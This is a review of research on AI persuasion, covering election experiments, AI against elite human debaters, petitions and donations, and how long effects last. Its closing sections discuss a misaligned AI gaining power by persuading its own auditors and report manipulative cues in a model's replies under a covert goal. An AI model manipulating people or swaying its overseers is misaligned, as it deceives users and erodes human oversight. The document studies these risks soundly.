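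The team also estimated persuasion across all conditions from both the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. With the total held constant, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive in any of the three experiments. For example, with the information prompt, Grok-3 made about as many accurate claims as GPT-4.5 and roughly three times as many inaccurate ones, but it was 3.7 points less persuasive.

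The evidence favours the view that inaccuracy is a by-product. That does not make false claims harmless, because if they had no effect, conditions with a higher share of them should have been less persuasive. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle's (2025) commentary accompanying the paper in *Science*, concludes that false claims persuaded people just as well as true ones. This is a reasonable reading, but the *Science* study did not measure it directly. A direct test would randomly assign people to hear true or false versions of the same claim.

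### The most persuasive combination

A real campaign could combine the best model, prompt and post-training. To estimate what that would achieve, the team trained a random forest to predict the opinion change from each combination of model, prompt, post-training and personalisation. They then picked the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects and measured how much those participants' opinions had changed. The prediction for each conversation came from a random forest trained on other conversations, to avoid selecting participants just because their opinions happened to change a lot.

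| | 500 selected conversations | All conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect (points) | 15.9 | 9.4 |
| Effect among people who initially disagreed (points) | 26.1 | 15.2 |
| Claims per conversation | 22.5 | 5.6 |
| Inaccurate claims (%) | 30 | 16 |

Multiplying the last two rows gives nearly 7 false claims per conversation in the selected, most persuasive group, compared with about 1 in the average conversation. The number of true claims also rose, from about 5 to 16.

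A campaign could get most of the 15.9-point effect without combining everything, by choosing a strong commercial model and telling it to use facts. With the information prompt, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 GPT-4o moved people by about 15.5 points, averaged over conversations with and without the reward model and personalisation. Other combinations might exceed 15.9 points, since the analysis could choose only among those the team had tried.

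### Taking the facts away

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested the role of facts by telling some models not to use them. Participants talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election (more than 2,300 participants), the 2025 Canadian federal election (about 1,500) or the 2025 Polish presidential election (about 2,100). Hause Lin and David Rand also worked on the *Science* study, so the two papers are not fully independent.

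The Canadian and Polish experiments included the ban on facts, and Scientific American reports that models arguing without evidence were less persuasive. The results for voting intentions are more mixed. In Canada, an ordinary conversation with a model supporting the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points when the model had to avoid facts. But the ban made no significant difference for his Liberal opponent, Mark Carney, or for either candidate in Poland. The Polish experiment could easily have missed a real difference, because it split its participants between two candidates and four strategies, leaving only about 260 people per group if the groups were equal.

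The US results show the limits of facts more clearly. A conversation with a model supporting Kamala Harris raised the share of people intending to vote for her by 2.1 percentage points, and one supporting Donald Trump raised his share by 1.4. Most voters already know a lot about presidential candidates and have firm views of them. The largest shift in opinion came in a separate experiment with 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, about which most people had probably heard fewer arguments.

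Lin and colleagues also found that in all three countries, models supporting the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those supporting the opponent, even though the team had told the models to be truthful. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute the difference to imbalances in what the models "know".

In Argyle's view, political decisions based on fabricated information fundamentally threaten democratic legitimacy, especially when the fabrication favours one side. Better accuracy would reduce that threat but might do little to reduce persuasion. The models in the *Nature* study made mostly accurate claims and still changed people's minds, and in the *Science* study persuasion depended much more on how many claims a model made than on how many were false.

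## Do these results amount to superhuman persuasion?

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence. *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (Lee, 2023) reported this as a warning. Altman did not define the phrase, which could mean persuading better than an ordinary person, persuading better than the best human persuaders in the same medium, or persuading almost anyone to believe or do almost anything.

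*Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?* (Hackenburg, 2026) previewed the team's latest experiments. Its subtitle, "The Science of Superhuman Persuasion", suggests a comparison with the best humans. But the fear that an AI could gain power through persuasion depends on something closer to an ability to persuade almost anyone.

### The contest with human experts

Hölbling and colleagues pooled earlier experiments and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested newer models against much stronger human persuaders, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. Three measured opinions on ten UK policies. Participants rated a policy before and after a typed conversation with an AI or a human, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

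The team recruited several groups of human persuaders. Some were ordinary Prolific workers, and others were the top performers in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to use and were paid for about eight hours of research. The 19 professional canvassers, from a UK fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The four best persuaders in each group, except the ordinary workers, won prizes of £250 to £1,000.

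| Human persuaders | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved people by about 14 points in the first two experiments, and about 13 when the team pooled all three. The first four leads in the table come from the pooled data. In the debaters' own experiment, the AI led by 6.0 points, which is the fairer baseline for judging the coaching.

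In two four-hour coaching sessions, 43 returning debaters could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's views, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Their messages grew longer and contained more facts, but they became only 1.0 point more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance.

No human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. This doesn't rule out a rare person who is more persuasive than the AI, because each persuader held only about 8 to 25 conversations and the statistical method pulls extreme estimates toward the group average. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. If every persuader had matched the AI, chance would have produced about 16 such estimates.

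Current models are more persuasive than ordinary people and the experts the team recruited, at least in typed conversations between strangers. Experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than debaters, and so might a friend or a family doctor. The experts also had to write every message on the spot, because the team had disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text.

### Why the AI won

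The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly. To test whether this explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues held some of the AI persuaders to about 55 words per message and a delay of 92 seconds. Their lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

This strengthens the earlier evidence that information drives persuasion, because the team directly limited how much the AI could write. The limit cut its fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment or of feeling understood. But the limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

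The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, to an implied total of only four or five. The constrained AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Apparently each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, and the unconstrained AI outperformed them by making more claims.

Participants were poor at spotting errors in this material. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims predicted participants' feeling that they had learned a lot as well as accurate claims did. If listeners can't filter out errors, the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend mainly on whoever builds and deploys it.

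An advantage that comes from volume may not carry over to other settings. A 294-word reply would take about two minutes to read aloud at a normal pace, so a spoken conversation, which the team did not test, would limit how much the model could say. In formal debates against human experts, a language model won only 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of 21 debaters, according to *This House Debates AI* (2026). But the raters were onlookers, and judging a debate is different from taking part in a conversation.

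### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion matters more if people act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a non-political chat.

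The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. With so few data points, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected, but the results for individual strategies also suggest that what changes opinions differs from what prompts action. The information prompt was among the best at changing attitudes but had the smallest effect on signing of the eight, at 16.2 points. The prompt that let the model combine all the other strategies had the largest, at 23.7 points.

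Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Much of the AI's success at getting people to act therefore came from mobilising sympathisers. That could matter a great deal in an election, but it is a weaker power than getting people to act against their own views.

In the expert study's fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 at raising donations with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children over seven years. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p. The team had told the model to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, so information may still prompt people to act when it describes what their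 action would achieve.

### How long the effects last

In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

In a longer follow-up to the expert study, from September 2026, which the team had not preregistered, 2,782 people rated the policies again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About 4.5 months after the charity conversations, participants received a new £1 bonus. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

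The effect that remained months later also suggests that participants were not merely trying to please the researchers, since politeness would be unlikely to last that long. But the effect of one conversation is small after half a year. A campaign would need to hold the conversation shortly before a vote or keep repeating it, and these experiments did not test whether repetition makes the effect last or grow.

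### Could AI move almost anyone to almost anything?

Even under favourable conditions, AI fell well short of this. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. That is a high conversion rate for one short chat, but most opponents still did not support the policy, even when it was one the debaters favoured.

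Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist, sees psychological reasons for such limits. Before these experiments, he said in an interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours that people have "open vigilance". They accept good arguments and reliable sources, but they check what they hear against their existing beliefs, and they tend to keep those beliefs when they can't tell whom to trust. He also argued that mass persuasion is limited mainly by attention, since an AI might write a more persuasive book than any human author but hardly anyone would read it.

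The new results support part of this account. Mercier expected personal conversation to be persuasive, citing the success of canvassers, but could not see how anyone would scale it up. AI removes the labour cost of conversation, but it doesn't give people more time to listen. Participants in the expert study typically spent 14 minutes talking about policy because researchers were paying them. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so a company that runs one doesn't have to compete for their attention in the same way.

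Participants' failure to notice false claims is harder to reconcile with vigilance. But Mercier gives most weight to the reputation of the source, and these participants did not know who or what they were talking to. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom first read a short warning that language models can be told to persuade and may present only one side. The warning cut the change in their views by 48% (interval 37% to 60%), without significantly lowering their trust in AI generally. Some of the drop could be reluctance to admit having been persuaded, but the result suggests that much of the AI's effect depends on people not being wary of it.

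Persuasion also varies by subject and country. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read one-sided information cards about a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Compared with the cards, the model was most effective on investments, less so on policy and least on health. The subjects are hard to rank from these results because the health cards were unusually persuasive and the model's safeguards may have made it less engaging on medical topics. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so findings from British volunteers may not hold elsewhere.

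### Who gains influence

Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasive AI could concentrate influence in two ways. Large companies, campaigns and governments could get the best systems first and use them in place of professional persuaders. Even if everyone had equal access, developers could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

The authors also think political influence could spread more widely. Cheap persuasion might help small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with richer rivals, and fact-filled conversations might leave citizens better informed, provided the facts are right and people can absorb them. They think the outcome depends partly on what AI replaces, since much political advocacy is already selective or misleading.

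### Persuasion as a route to power

Some researchers worry that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of the people it is meant to serve, could gain power through persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that such a system might influence the people who audit it, so it might not have to sway a whole population.

Several findings make superhuman persuasion more plausible. AI can already beat expert persuaders in text, post-training can make it more persuasive without a larger model, and its operator can run many copies at once for far less than it would cost to hire as many people. Auditors and company staff also read a model's output as part of their job, so limited attention is less of an obstacle to persuading them.

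Persuading someone in these experiments is very different from persuading someone to give an AI power. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to a stranger for a few minutes and had little to lose by agreeing. An official deciding whether to give an AI more control would have advisers, time to check its claims and much more at stake. Knowledge of an issue seems to help people resist a little, since the AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among participants who knew an issue relatively well and 7.0 among those who knew less. Identity checks could keep an AI from reaching its targets. Rival persuaders, including other AI systems, would also argue back, whereas the participants heard from only one side. The results suggest that persuasion would be a useful tool for a misaligned AI, but they do not show that it could win power by persuasion alone.

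These results also don't show that a model would try to persuade anyone unprompted, since researchers gave every AI persuader its goal. The DeepMind study comes closest to testing this. When the researchers gave the model a covert goal without telling it to manipulate people, 8.8% of its replies still contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt. The figure rose to 30.3% when they told it to use such cues, but the instruction usually didn't make it more successful at changing beliefs or behaviour.

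In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman later worried that one model talking with the whole world might subtly convince people of something by accident. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that he finds people "pretty hard to persuade". *Artificial Influence* (2023) raises the related concern that AI systems could become more persuasive as they form ongoing relationships with users. The experiments can't settle this disagreement because none of them followed people through months of repeated contact with the same AI, and none tested political or corporate leaders.
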